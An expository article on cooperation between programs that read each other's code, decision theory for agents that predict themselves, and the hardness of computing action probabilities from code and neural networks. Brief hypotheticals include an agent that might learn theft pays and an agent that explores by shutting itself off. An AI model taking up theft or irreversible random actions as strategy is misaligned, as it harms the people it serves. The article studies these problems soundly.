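A more robust program would respond to what the other program does. It could run the other program and copy its action, but if both players submit such a program, each one runs the other forever. To avoid this, Oesterheld's 2019 program gives with a small probability, ε, without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

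If ε is 0.05 and both players submit this program, Alice's program will probably simulate Bob's, which will probably simulate Alice's, and so on. After 19 simulations on average, one of them draws a number below 0.05 and gives. Each earlier simulation copies the action of the one it started, so Alice's real program gives as well. The same happens on Bob's side, so both players get $3. Against a program that always takes, Oesterheld's program gives only 5 per cent of the time.

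To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose Bob submits a program that takes with probability q. He gains q dollars directly, on average. The probability that Alice's program gives falls by (1 − ε)q, and each refusal costs him $3. His average net change is q − 3(1 − ε)q, which is negative for any ε below two thirds. The simulated Bob draws different random numbers from the real one, so Alice's program often refuses when he has given and gives when he has taken. That doesn't affect the result, because a refusal costs Bob $3 whatever he does.

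Other programs search for a proof that the program they face will cooperate. These programs can cooperate with each other, and Oesterheld has argued that they can also cooperate with his simulating program. But Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas running one is straightforward.

Programs that read each other can also cooperate in a trust game. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2, where it doubles to $6. Player 2 can keep all of it or return $4. Player 1 submits a program that runs Player 2's program twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4. If Player 2's program keeps all $6 with probability q, it passes both tests with probability (1 − q)², and Player 2 earns (1 − q)² ×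 (2 + 4q) dollars on average, which is highest when q is zero. One test wouldn't be enough, because Player 2 could then raise the average from $2 to $2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time.

With the payoffs of Alice's basic trust game, the same method needs four test runs, provided they cost nothing. Alice learns much less about the robot from four runs than she would from the exact probabilities. The method works because her program will refuse to lend after a single bad run, even if she would still expect to gain by lending, and because Bob can read this in her code before he decides which robot to send. Alice can therefore commit herself, which she could not do when she could read the robot's code but Bob could not read hers.

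### Shared random numbers

With three players, Oesterheld's 2019 program may never finish running. If each program simulates both opponents with probability 0.95, most simulations start two more, and the process ends only about 5 per cent of the time.

Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the list. Each simulated program finds a lower count, so the simulations must end. The process works like a repeated game whose earlier rounds are simulated. A program whose count is five computes what every program would have done in five earlier rounds and responds to that history. No program can determine whether its own round is the real one.

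With this common list, a "folk theorem" holds, which is the usual name for a result that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Some set of these programs reaches, in equilibrium, any average payoffs that the players could achieve by following a joint plan, which may involve chance, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold them down to by punishing them.

Oesterheld told Filan that he had "very mixed feelings" about theorems of this kind, because they allow bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player could always give while the other gives only 60 per cent of the time. The first would make $1.80 and the second $3.40, and the first would accept this because it would otherwise make only $1.

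The theorem fails if each program has only its own random numbers. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the other two cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. A single lawyer can't stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate's program uses its private random numbers to defect three quarters of the time. Each of the other programs simulates it with different random numbers and gets a defection at most three quarters of the time, so they both hire lawyers at most nine sixteenths of the time. The first pirate then makes 10.75 gold pieces on average, compared with 10 for cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still makes about 10.66.

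With the common list, the other programs would both see the same thing. They can also detect whether a simulated program has looked at its private numbers, and punish it for doing so. Without the list, Cooper and colleagues prove that full cooperation between the pirates isn't an equilibrium for any programs that learn about each other only through simulation. (The proof excludes programs that might refuse to halt when they dislike what they see.)

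Players without shared random numbers lose less than this example suggests. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, private random numbers are enough for nearly the whole folk theorem. The players lose only the joint plans that depend on a common chance event. Shared random numbers matter most when a punishment works only if several players carry it out at the same moment.

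They also require the players to agree beforehand on where the random numbers come from. Filan pointed out that there are many public sources and no obvious one to use. Oesterheld accepted that this was a disadvantage compared with his original program, which needs no such agreement. He said small differences in ε would matter less because the programs would still halt, although the comparison with a repeated game would no longer hold exactly.

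### Private information

Reading an agent's code doesn't reveal what the agent has observed. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies program games in which each side has such private information. In one example, a country offers another a division of disputed territory, and they go to war if the second country refuses. The second country knows whether its own army is strong or weak, but the first doesn't. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, which a strong opponent rejects, and both suffer a war they could have avoided.

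The second country could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without knowing this, the first country won't risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. So a strong country may refuse inspection and fight, even though disclosure is possible and would prevent the war.

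Conditional disclosure avoids this. Each side submits a device that reveals that side's private information only if the other side's device is committed to doing the same and to carrying out the agreed plan. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. The second country can then admit the inspectors, because the first has committed not to use their findings for an attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. Every achievable set of payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player, knowing their own private information, expects at least as much as they could get while the others punished them. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. The theorem assumes that the players have a common random signal and that disclosure is verifiable, so a player can withhold information but cannot falsify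 it. Verifiability is a strong assumption for an agent's observations, because a sensor log may be hard to authenticate even if it is easy to copy.

They also give a version, based on Oesterheld's, in which the programs simulate each other and their texts don't have to match. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, because each program still cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which a cheat can exploit. If ε is 0.01, nobody can gain more than about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program.

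In practice, reading an agent's code may reveal too much. If the program stores private information alongside the strategy, anyone who receives the whole program gets both, before any condition has been met. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the two in separate modules, so that an agent can show only the code for its strategy. They also suggest that agents put copies of themselves in a sealed environment. The copies would read each other in full but report only what their devices had agreed to release, and the environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They say that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and the ability to commit that their theorem requires.

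An agent may be able to read only part of another's code. Oesterheld gave the example of a player who submits a prompt for a language model. The opponent can read the prompt but may not have the model's weights, or may not be able to learn much from them. Oesterheld suggested language models as a good subject for experiments on partly readable programs. He also thought that seeing less of each other's code might sometimes help the players, because it could leave fewer bad equilibria.

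## What happens when the agent reasons about its predictor, or about its own code?

In the trust game, Alice reads the robot's code before she acts, but the robot doesn't need to reason about her. Other agents have to decide how to act when a predictor has already read their code and acted on its forecast. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first wrote about.

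A transparent box holds $1,000, and an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because it judges an action by the results to expect given that the agent takes it. Agents that take one box nearly always find the million, and agents that take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because it judges an action only by what it causes. The money is already in place, and whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. In Gardner's 1974 *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick reported that of the first 148 readers to write in, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both.

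### Three predictors and a noisy agent

Suppose the agent's choice depends on a noisy sensor, and the readings that make it take one box have probability p. The predictor knows the agent's code and the sensor's error rates.

If the predictor forecasts the more likely action, it fills the opaque box whenever p, the agent's probability of one-boxing, is above one half. The agent earns 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average, which is highest when p is just above one half. A forum post called *Cheating Omega* proposes using a quantum coin to make the choice, so as to earn more than an ordinary one-boxer. Against this predictor, an agent whose coin slightly favours one-boxing would earn about $1,000,500 on average.

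A predictor that runs a copy of the agent with independent noise fills the box with probability p, whatever the agent goes on to do. The agent collects the extra $1,000 when it takes both boxes, so its expected payoff is:

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

With shared noise, the copy always does what the agent does. The agent gets $1,000,000 with probability p and $1,000 otherwise, so its expected payoff is the same.

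| Predictor | Expected payoff, p = 0.6 | Expected payoff, p = 0.9 | Chance of the million if the agent takes one box (p = 0.9) | Chance of the million if it takes both (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the likelier action | $1,000,400 | $1,000,100 | 100% | 100% |
| Copy with independent noise | $600,400 | $900,100 | 90% | 90% |
| Copy with shared noise | $600,400 | $900,100 | 100% | 0% |

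The last two columns are for an observer who already knows p. This observer learns nothing about the box from the agent's choice when the noise is independent, but can infer exactly what is in the box when the noise is shared. So an agent that knows its own policy, and compares the two actions by conditioning on each, finds that taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under independent noise and worse by $999,000 under shared noise. Yet in both cases the policy with the highest expected payoff is p = 1.

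An observer who doesn't know p can learn about the box from the agent's choice, even when the noise is independent, because the choice is evidence about the policy that the predictor examined. If p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the chance that the box contains the million is 82 per cent after the agent takes one box and 18 per cent after it takes both.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied agents that learn by trial and error how to act when facing the predictor with independent noise. Such an agent estimates how well each action pays under its current policy and shifts towards the better one. The paper proves that if the agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be what philosophers call ratifiable, meaning that every action in it is the best available given the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem,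 the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, so if the agent settles on a policy, it will be this one, which is the worst.

The two kinds of copy give equal payoffs only because Newcomb's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the prediction and a part that depends on the action. Bell and colleagues also discuss a problem in which Death predicts whether a traveller will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits in the predicted city. A traveller who chooses at random, with equal chances, survives half the time if Death's prediction uses independent noise, but always dies if the noise is shared.

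### How many copies of the random variable are there?

In 2012, Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, raised a question about shared noise in the thread under *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. He was studying agents that choose by proving theorems about the results of their own actions. When such an agent can prove what it will do, it can draw badly wrong conclusions about the alternatives. A commenter, Dmytry, suggested preventing this by assuming a tiny probability that the agent changes its mind.

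Slepnev objected that the random changes would have to be perfectly correlated across all copies of the agent, or the result would be something like causal decision theory. Dmytry replied that this was "too bad" for such theories, because nobody can build an agent in our universe without some slight uncorrelated randomness in its output. Slepnev answered that his agents could handle a random world, but he had doubts about relying on randomness to get rid of bad proofs. He asked how many independent copies of V the world contains, if V is the random variable that makes the agent change its mind.

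Suppose Newcomb's predictor and the agent use the same V. The agent's action is then evidence about what is in the box, and conditioning on it favours taking one box. But whoever wrote V into both places has told the agent where its copy is, and finding the copy was the hard part of the problem. If the predictor and the agent use independent Vs, a random change in the agent's decision doesn't affect the copy, and conditioning on V gives no information about how the prediction depends on the code. The agent still has to work out this dependence by logic.

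Nobody in the thread gave a lasting answer to this form of the question. Dmytry's earlier reply is surely right about hardware, but it makes Slepnev's problem worse, because uncorrelated randomness is the kind that doesn't help.

An agent can find it hard to locate its copies even when the world is a short program. *Controlling Constant Programs*, which discusses Slepnev's model, writes Newcomb's problem as a program that computes the agent's choice with one routine and the prediction with another. The routines always give the same output but can have quite different code, so an agent that searched the world program for its own code would miss the prediction routine.

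### Nozick's rule about randomising

Nozick added a rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will base its choice on a random event, such as a coin toss or the colour of the next object the agent happens to see. If sensor noise also counted as a random event, an agent that took one box 99.9 per cent of the time would make $1 on average, while one that always took one box would make $1,000,000. No physical agent is perfectly reliable, so the rule only makes sense if it applies to deliberate randomising. Bell and colleagues drop the rule, arguing that AI systems can at least act pseudo-randomly and that anyone with their source code may be able to predict the probabilities.

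Shared noise is a much stronger assumption than independent noise. The physicist George Fredericks, one of Gardner's readers, objected that the predictor would need to know every light signal that was going to reach the chooser's eyes, and that this information would have to travel faster than light. His objection doesn't affect a predictor with independent noise, because that predictor needs only the probabilities. Leslie (1991) imagines a chooser who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment as randomly as he could, and has always found a note from a "Professor Laplace" who had foreseen the choice. Such a record would be strong evidence that the professor somehow knew the random draws themselves.

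### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own code can be its own predictor, and this causes trouble even when no one else is involved. In the five-and-ten problem, described in *Embedded Agency*, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it has worked out from its code that it will take the $5. To check whether that is wise, it needs to know what it would get by taking the $10, an action to which it now gives probability zero:

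P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

So the value of the better action is undefined. A perfect reasoner that knows its code and its input always has this problem, because it is certain which action it will take.

Agents that reason by proof can fail in a stranger way. Suppose the agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. There seems to be no such proof to find. But consider this statement:

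S: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of S would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's proof system can prove this from the agent's code. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "a proof of S would make S true", it can prove S. Given enough time, then, the agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5. More thinking can't correct the mistake, since the proof is valid.

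Taking the shortest proof first helps in simple cases, because it is easy to prove that each note is worth its face value. But Slepnev points out that if the $10 came only after some long calculation, a genuine proof would have to work through the calculation, while the spurious proof could skip it and stay short.

The same failure can occur when an agent reasons with probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that gets its probabilities from a simulated betting market on mathematical statements. A rich trader bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly, on the condition that the bet is cancelled if the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent believes the market price, so it takes the $5. This cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time. A commenter on the post notes that stricter logical rules for the market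 would fix this example, but not decisions whose results are too hard to prove.

People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may think they would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is absurd but harmless because it concerns the worse action, whereas the formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about the better one.

### Exploring at random

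One remedy is for the agent to take each action at random with a small probability ε. Every action then has a positive probability, and the agent eventually sees what each one leads to. *Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. The equivalent for agents that reason by proof is the "chicken rule", which makes an agent take a different action if it proves that it will take a particular one. Its proof system then can't rule out any action, and given enough time the agent proves that each note is worth its face value.

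Exploration can be risky. If an agent explores with probability ε of one in a thousand at each decision, it has a 63 per cent chance of acting at random at least once in a thousand decisions, and some actions can't be undone. In the comments on *Decision Theory* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that explores by shutting itself off. He suggests that an agent could explore very rarely and otherwise learn from simulated worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. This works only if nothing in the agent's surroundings responds to what it does in those other worlds. Random exploration is also hard to justify in principle. On the usual Bayesian view, as Icard notes in *Why Be Random?*, randomising is rational only between options that look equally good, which is not when an agent most needs to explore.

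An action taken at random can also have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may not be able to foresee a random theft, or may think it pointless to punish one. The agent could conclude from random thefts that stealing is worthwhile, but if it stole as a policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

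Bell and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day and other drivers don't know which. The careful days will probably look better because they have fewer accidents. But if the car is careful every day and other drivers learn this, they may cut in front of it, so journeys take much longer and some of the safety benefit is lost.

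*Two Major Obstacles* shows how the same problem misleads an agent in a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent gets a modest reward for taking the $10 and a much bigger one for being predicted to take the $5. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so neither can foresee when the agent will explore. The prediction therefore stays the same whenever the agent explores, and taking the $10 earns more reward. The agent learns to take the $10 almost every time and loses the bigger reward. Garrabrant argues in his comments that giving an agent private random bits that affect nothing else amounts to giving it causal decision theory.

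### Does observation noise solve the problem?

Noisy sensors already make an agent somewhat unpredictable. A fire alarm example can test whether this removes the need for exploration. Suppose the probability of a fire is 0.01, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.99 if there is a fire and 0.05 if there isn't. The agent's code makes it leave the building if and only if the alarm sounds.

Before it has heard anything, the agent can't be sure what it will do. The alarm sounds with probability 0.0594, so both leaving and staying are possible and it can condition on either:

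P(fire | leaves) = 0.0099 / 0.0594 ≈ 17%

P(fire | stays) = 0.0001 / 0.9406 ≈ 0.01%

On these figures, leaving looks extremely dangerous. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit in time by leaving, and a fire adds a loss of 10 units in belongings. If it stays and there is a fire, it loses 100 units. The expected loss is then about 2.67 given that it leaves and 0.01 given that it stays. An agent that chose by these numbers would stay in the building whether or not the alarm sounded.

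In Gardner's column, Nozick describes the same mistake. A man may have inherited a gene from his father that causes both a fatal disease and a scholarly temperament. He would rather be an academic, but becomes a baseball player because academics are more likely to have the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career can't change who his father was.

Defenders of evidential decision theory usually reply with the tickle defence. The gene influences the man's choice through his inclinations, and he can feel those inclinations (the "tickle") before he chooses. Once he has taken them into account, his choice gives him no further evidence about the gene. For the fire agent, the tickle is the alarm. After it sounds, the chance of a fire is 17 per cent whether the agent leaves or stays. The expected loss is still 2.67 for leaving but rises to 16.7 for staying,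 so the agent should leave.

But the agent can't get the figure of 16.7 by conditioning on its own action. Its code makes it leave whenever the alarm sounds, so "the alarm sounds and the agent stays" has probability zero, and conditioning on it gives 0/0 again. The figure depends on the extra assumption that staying would not change the chance of a fire. Observation noise makes the action uncertain only until the observation arrives. After that, the agent has the right evidence but can't use conditioning to assess the action it won't take.

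Noise that enters after the agent decides does make the calculation possible. If a loose relay reverses the agent's decision one time in a hundred, whether or not there is a fire, the agent sometimes stays after an alarm. The chance of a fire when it does is 17 per cent, which is the right answer. But if heat makes the relay more likely to fail, so that the agent stays after an alarm with probability 0.1 in a fire and 0.001 otherwise, conditioning on staying gives a 95 per cent chance of a fire. This figure is well defined, but it is the chance of a fire when the relay has failed, not the chance if the agent chose to stay.

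*Embedded Agency* has a similar example of an agent that always takes the left path because it could only go right if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and other things would go wrong. Making the agent uncertain about which situation it is in doesn't help either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for that case. When a commenter proposed adding an "inconsequential grain of uncertainty", Garrabrant replied that the grain would have to be real exploration, because uncertainty about an action the agent never takes would be unjustified.

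### Ways of evaluating an action that the code rules out

The most direct response is to stop deriving "what would happen if" from conditional probabilities or proofs. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses this for an agent that has to cross a river by a bridge rigged to explode if the agent's crossing shows its own logic to be inconsistent. The agent can prove that crossing would show this, so it doesn't cross. The proposed solution is to let the agent hold beliefs about hypothetical actions that don't have to follow from its conditional beliefs. It could then believe that the bridge would hold if it crossed. This removes the faulty inference, but doesn't explain where sensible hypothetical beliefs should come from. *Embedded Agency* objects that calling these beliefs subjective doesn't explain how intelligent agents manage to choose well.

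Causal decision theory is one way to work out what would follow from each action. It holds fixed everything that the action doesn't affect, such as the fire, and it gives the right answer for the alarm. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) shows how a predictor with old source code can exploit an agent that uses it. In the paper's example, a researcher uses a copy of the agent's original code to predict how the agent will respond to blackmail, then decides whether to release a virus. The agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides, and it would do better to become an agent that never pays. But it treats the researcher's copy as causally separate from anything it does now, so it sees no benefit in changing and pays the blackmailer. The paper finds a similar instability in evidential decision theory.

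Another response is to choose a whole policy before any observation arrives, as updateless decision theory recommends. *Controlling Constant Programs* allows for this by having the agent make one unconditional choice of a program that maps observations to actions. The fire agent has four deterministic policies to compare:

| Policy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Leave only when the alarm sounds | 0.17 |
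| Never leave | 1.00 |
| Always leave | 1.10 |
| Leave only when the alarm is silent | 1.93 |

Each figure is an average over fires and alarms, and none requires the agent to condition on its own action. With the same method, the expected payoff in the noisy version of Newcomb's problem rises with p under both shared and independent noise, so the best policy is to take one box at every sensor reading.

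Choosing a policy in advance can also protect secrets. In a game from *Embedded Agency*, a player draws a high or low card with equal chances and may show it to an opponent, who then gives an honest probability q that the card is high. The player loses q² dollars. A player who decides after seeing a low card will show it and lose nothing. The opponent can then infer that any hidden card is high, so the player loses $1 on every high card and 50 cents on average. A player who commits to never showing the card loses 25 cents each time, because q stays at 1/2.

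This approach assumes that the agent can list every possible observation in advance and assign it a probability, which no agent smaller than its world can do. The approach is even harder to apply when the uncertainty is logical. *Two Major Obstacles* explains that nobody knows how to make an agent disregard the result of a calculation as it can disregard a card, because a reasoner that learns mathematics gradually has no fixed starting beliefs to return to. The five-and-ten problem can also recur when the agent chooses a policy. A designer can compare the four fire policies by imagining four different agents, but an agent that can work out which policy its own code will choose must again ask what would happen if it did something it won't do.

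Reflective oracles deal with the paradoxes of self-prediction. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than q?", even when the program consults the oracle itself. It must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below, but at exactly q it may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite answer would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

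A fixed-point argument, like those used to prove that equilibria exist in game theory, proves that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently. Agents that use this oracle can assign accurate probabilities to their own actions and those of similar agents, and if each picks its best action, they play a Nash equilibrium. However, no ordinary computer can implement the oracle exactly. The standard agents built on it compare actions by feeding each one into a model of the world as an input. This doesn't specify what would happen if their own code produced a different output. In Newcomb's problem with independent noise, such an agent treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed and takes both boxes.

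## Can the action probabilities be computed from the code?

No single method that runs on an ordinary computer can calculate the action probabilities of every program from its code. Even when a program always finishes quickly, calculating them exactly can take far too long. A reflective oracle, which nobody can build, would give a predictor these probabilities for any program.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

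The halting problem is to work out, from a program's code and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method gets this right for every program.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program's code and uses H to check whether that program would halt if given its own code. D runs forever if H answers "halts", and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so H can't exist. The reflective oracle in the last section avoided a similar contradiction by answering at random, but H has to give a definite answer.

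Henry Gordon Rice extended this in his 1951 doctoral thesis to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever switches the heating on. We could then find out whether a calculation Q halts by checking a program that first runs Q and then switches the heating on. That program switches the heating on if and only if Q halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Much the same construction works for other kinds of behaviour.

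No method can calculate an action probability for every program, because that probability is a fact about the program's behaviour. This is true even with no noise and a probability that must be 0 or 1.

### Bounds in place of exact values

A predictor might settle for bounds on the probability. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) shows how hard such bounds are to compute for programs that can toss coins, loop without limit and store numbers of any size. One of its proofs uses a program similar to the following. The program tosses a fair coin. On heads it acts at once, and on tails it runs another program, Q, and then acts. The probability that it acts is 1 if Q halts and 1/2 if Q doesn't, so a method that could always estimate this probability to within 0.2 would solve the halting problem.

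The predictor can still compute lower bounds on the probability of an action. It tries every sequence of up to k coin tosses, runs the program for k steps on each, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that have led to the action. As k grows, this total never falls, and it converges to the true probability. In the example, the total stays at one half until Q halts. If Q hasn't halted after a million steps, the predictor can't tell whether the total will ever rise to one.

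Upper bounds are harder to find than lower bounds. Suppose a program tosses a coin until it gets heads, runs Q with the number of tails as its input, and then acts. It acts with probability 1 only if Q halts on every input. Even a predictor that could solve the halting problem for any single input would have to check infinitely many inputs to confirm this. Kaminski and Katoen prove that no method can list all the valid upper bounds, although one can list all the valid lower bounds.

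This difficulty disappears if the program is certain to stop. A lower bound on the probability that it does *not* act then gives an upper bound on the probability that it does, and the two bounds converge on the answer. Averages can still be hard to bound from above, because a very rare outcome can involve a very large amount. In another of Kaminski and Katoen's examples, translated into money, a program uses coin tosses to pick two whole numbers, i and k. It picks each value of k with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If Q halts on input i after exactly k steps, the program pays out 2ᵏ⁺¹ dollars, and otherwise nothing. For each i on which Q halts, the average payment is $1, so the overall average is $1 if Q halts on every input and less if it doesn't. The program stops with probability 1, yet no method can find every upper bound on its average payment.

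Measures of spread are even harder to compute. Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja (2016) prove in *Inferring Covariances for Probabilistic Programs* that no algorithm can list even the lower bounds on variances.

### What these theorems leave open

Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that accepts any program and always finishes with the right answer. Some programs, such as the one-line heating controller, are easy to analyse. A checker can also handle many programs correctly and return "don't know" for the rest, or it can accept only programs that are written in a restricted language or come with a proof. A programmer who wants others to be able to check an agent can write it in a way that makes checking easier.

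Nobody has yet been able to compute the action probabilities of some short programs. For example, a heating controller could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and switch the heating on when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is still unproved, states that there is no such number. The controller has no sensor and draws no random numbers, so the probability that it ever switches the heating on is either 0 or 1, but nobody knows which.

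A time limit solves this problem. If the controller has to give up after an hour, the predictor can run it for an hour to see what it does. Most agents in use have some limit like this. A heating controller has to decide before its next reading, and the program around a language model cuts off the reply at a maximum length. An agent with a time limit always halts and can read only a limited amount of input. A predictor with unlimited computing power could therefore run it on every possible input and add up the probabilities, as in the formulas for the mail robot. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this calculation, but the number of inputs makes it impractical.

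### Counting inputs

Suppose a robot reads three random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It acts only if they satisfy this formula:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

In words, at least one of the first two bits must be 1, the third must be 1 if the first is, and the second and third must not both be 1. There are eight possible inputs.

| x₁ x₂ x₃ | x₁ or x₂ | not x₁ or x₃ | not x₂ or not x₃ | Robot acts |
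|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 0 0 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 0 1 0 | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| 0 1 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1 0 0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1 0 1 | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| 1 1 0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1 1 1 | yes | yes | no | no |

Two inputs out of eight satisfy the formula, so the robot acts with probability 0.25. With n bits, the probability is:

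P(acts) = (number of satisfying inputs) / 2ⁿ

The three conditions share bits, so they aren't independent, and multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer. Each condition holds for six of the eight inputs, or with probability 0.75, so multiplying would give 0.75³, or about 0.42. If no two conditions had a bit in common, multiplying would give the right answer immediately, however many bits there were. When they overlap, nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. Trying all the inputs for a formula with 100 bits, at a billion a second, would take about 40 trillion years, although the robot can evaluate the formula on any one input almost instantly.

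#P ("sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting how many inputs pass some quick test. A problem is #P-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Counting the inputs that satisfy a formula is #P-complete, so an exact action probability can be as hard to find as the answer to any problem in #P. Most computer scientists expect that #P-complete problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved this.

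### Exact values, estimates and zeros

A predictor who wants a guarantee may not need the exact probability, only whether it is zero, meaning that no input satisfies the formula. Whether some input satisfies it is a question in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Here, a single input that makes the robot act proves that it can. But deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete once the conditions may involve three bits each, so there is probably no method that is always fast. Calculating the exact probability is at least as hard, since it would also reveal whether such an input exists, and it can be much harder. When each condition involves only two bits, as in the example, a fast method can determine whether any input satisfies them all, but counting those inputs is still #P-complete.

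Estimating the probability to within a fixed margin of error, such as three percentage points, is easier than computing it exactly. The predictor runs the program on randomly drawn bits and records how often it acts. About a thousand runs are usually enough, whether the formula has three bits or a hundred, because the number of runs needed depends on the margin, not the number of possible inputs.

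The same estimate is little help in deciding whether the probability is zero. If exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs makes the robot act, a thousand runs will almost certainly produce no action. The resulting estimate of 0 per cent is extremely accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the robot never acts. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would be zero exactly when the true probability is zero, so computing one is at least as hard as answering the NP-complete question.

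Sampling can also fail once the predictor has learnt something. Suppose the robot beeps if its bits satisfy the formula, then turns left if x₁ is 1 and right if it is 0. A predictor who hears the beep wants to know the probability of a left turn. If only one input in 2¹⁰⁰ causes a beep, random runs won't produce any beeps. The probability of a left turn after a beep is either 0 or 1, so an estimate with an error of less than one half would reveal the first bit of the rare input. The same method would reveal the other bits, so estimating the probability is as hard as finding the input.

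Estimates are also least useful close to a decision threshold. In the basic trust game, Bob wants to send a robot that cooperates exactly 83.3 per cent of the time, the lowest rate Alice will accept. If she can estimate the rate only to within three percentage points, she may accept a robot that cooperates 81 per cent of the time or refuse one that cooperates 85 per cent.

### The same limits in neural networks

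A neural network can calculate a logical formula. In a common design, each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For two bits x and y, "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1), and "x or y" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a ReLU network that outputs the number of conditions its input bits satisfy. For n bits and m conditions of up to three bits each, it needs 4n + 2m + 1 nodes besides the inputs. That is 19 nodes for the example above and about 1,200 for a formula with 100 bits and 400 conditions, so even a very small network can be hard to analyse.

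In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) studied how to count the inputs that lead a network to an unsafe output. Their term for the unsafe share of all inputs is the violation rate. They proved that exact counting is #P-complete by matching each input that satisfies a formula with one unsafe input of a network.

One of the paper's examples is a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 possible inputs, 8,951 are unsafe, a violation rate of 87.7 per cent. With five inputs at the same resolution there would be about 10 billion combinations, and with ten about 10²⁰. The paper's exact method avoids testing every point by splitting the input space into ever smaller regions until a verification tool can show that each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 nodes, this took three to four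 hours for two inputs and hadn't finished after 24 hours for five.

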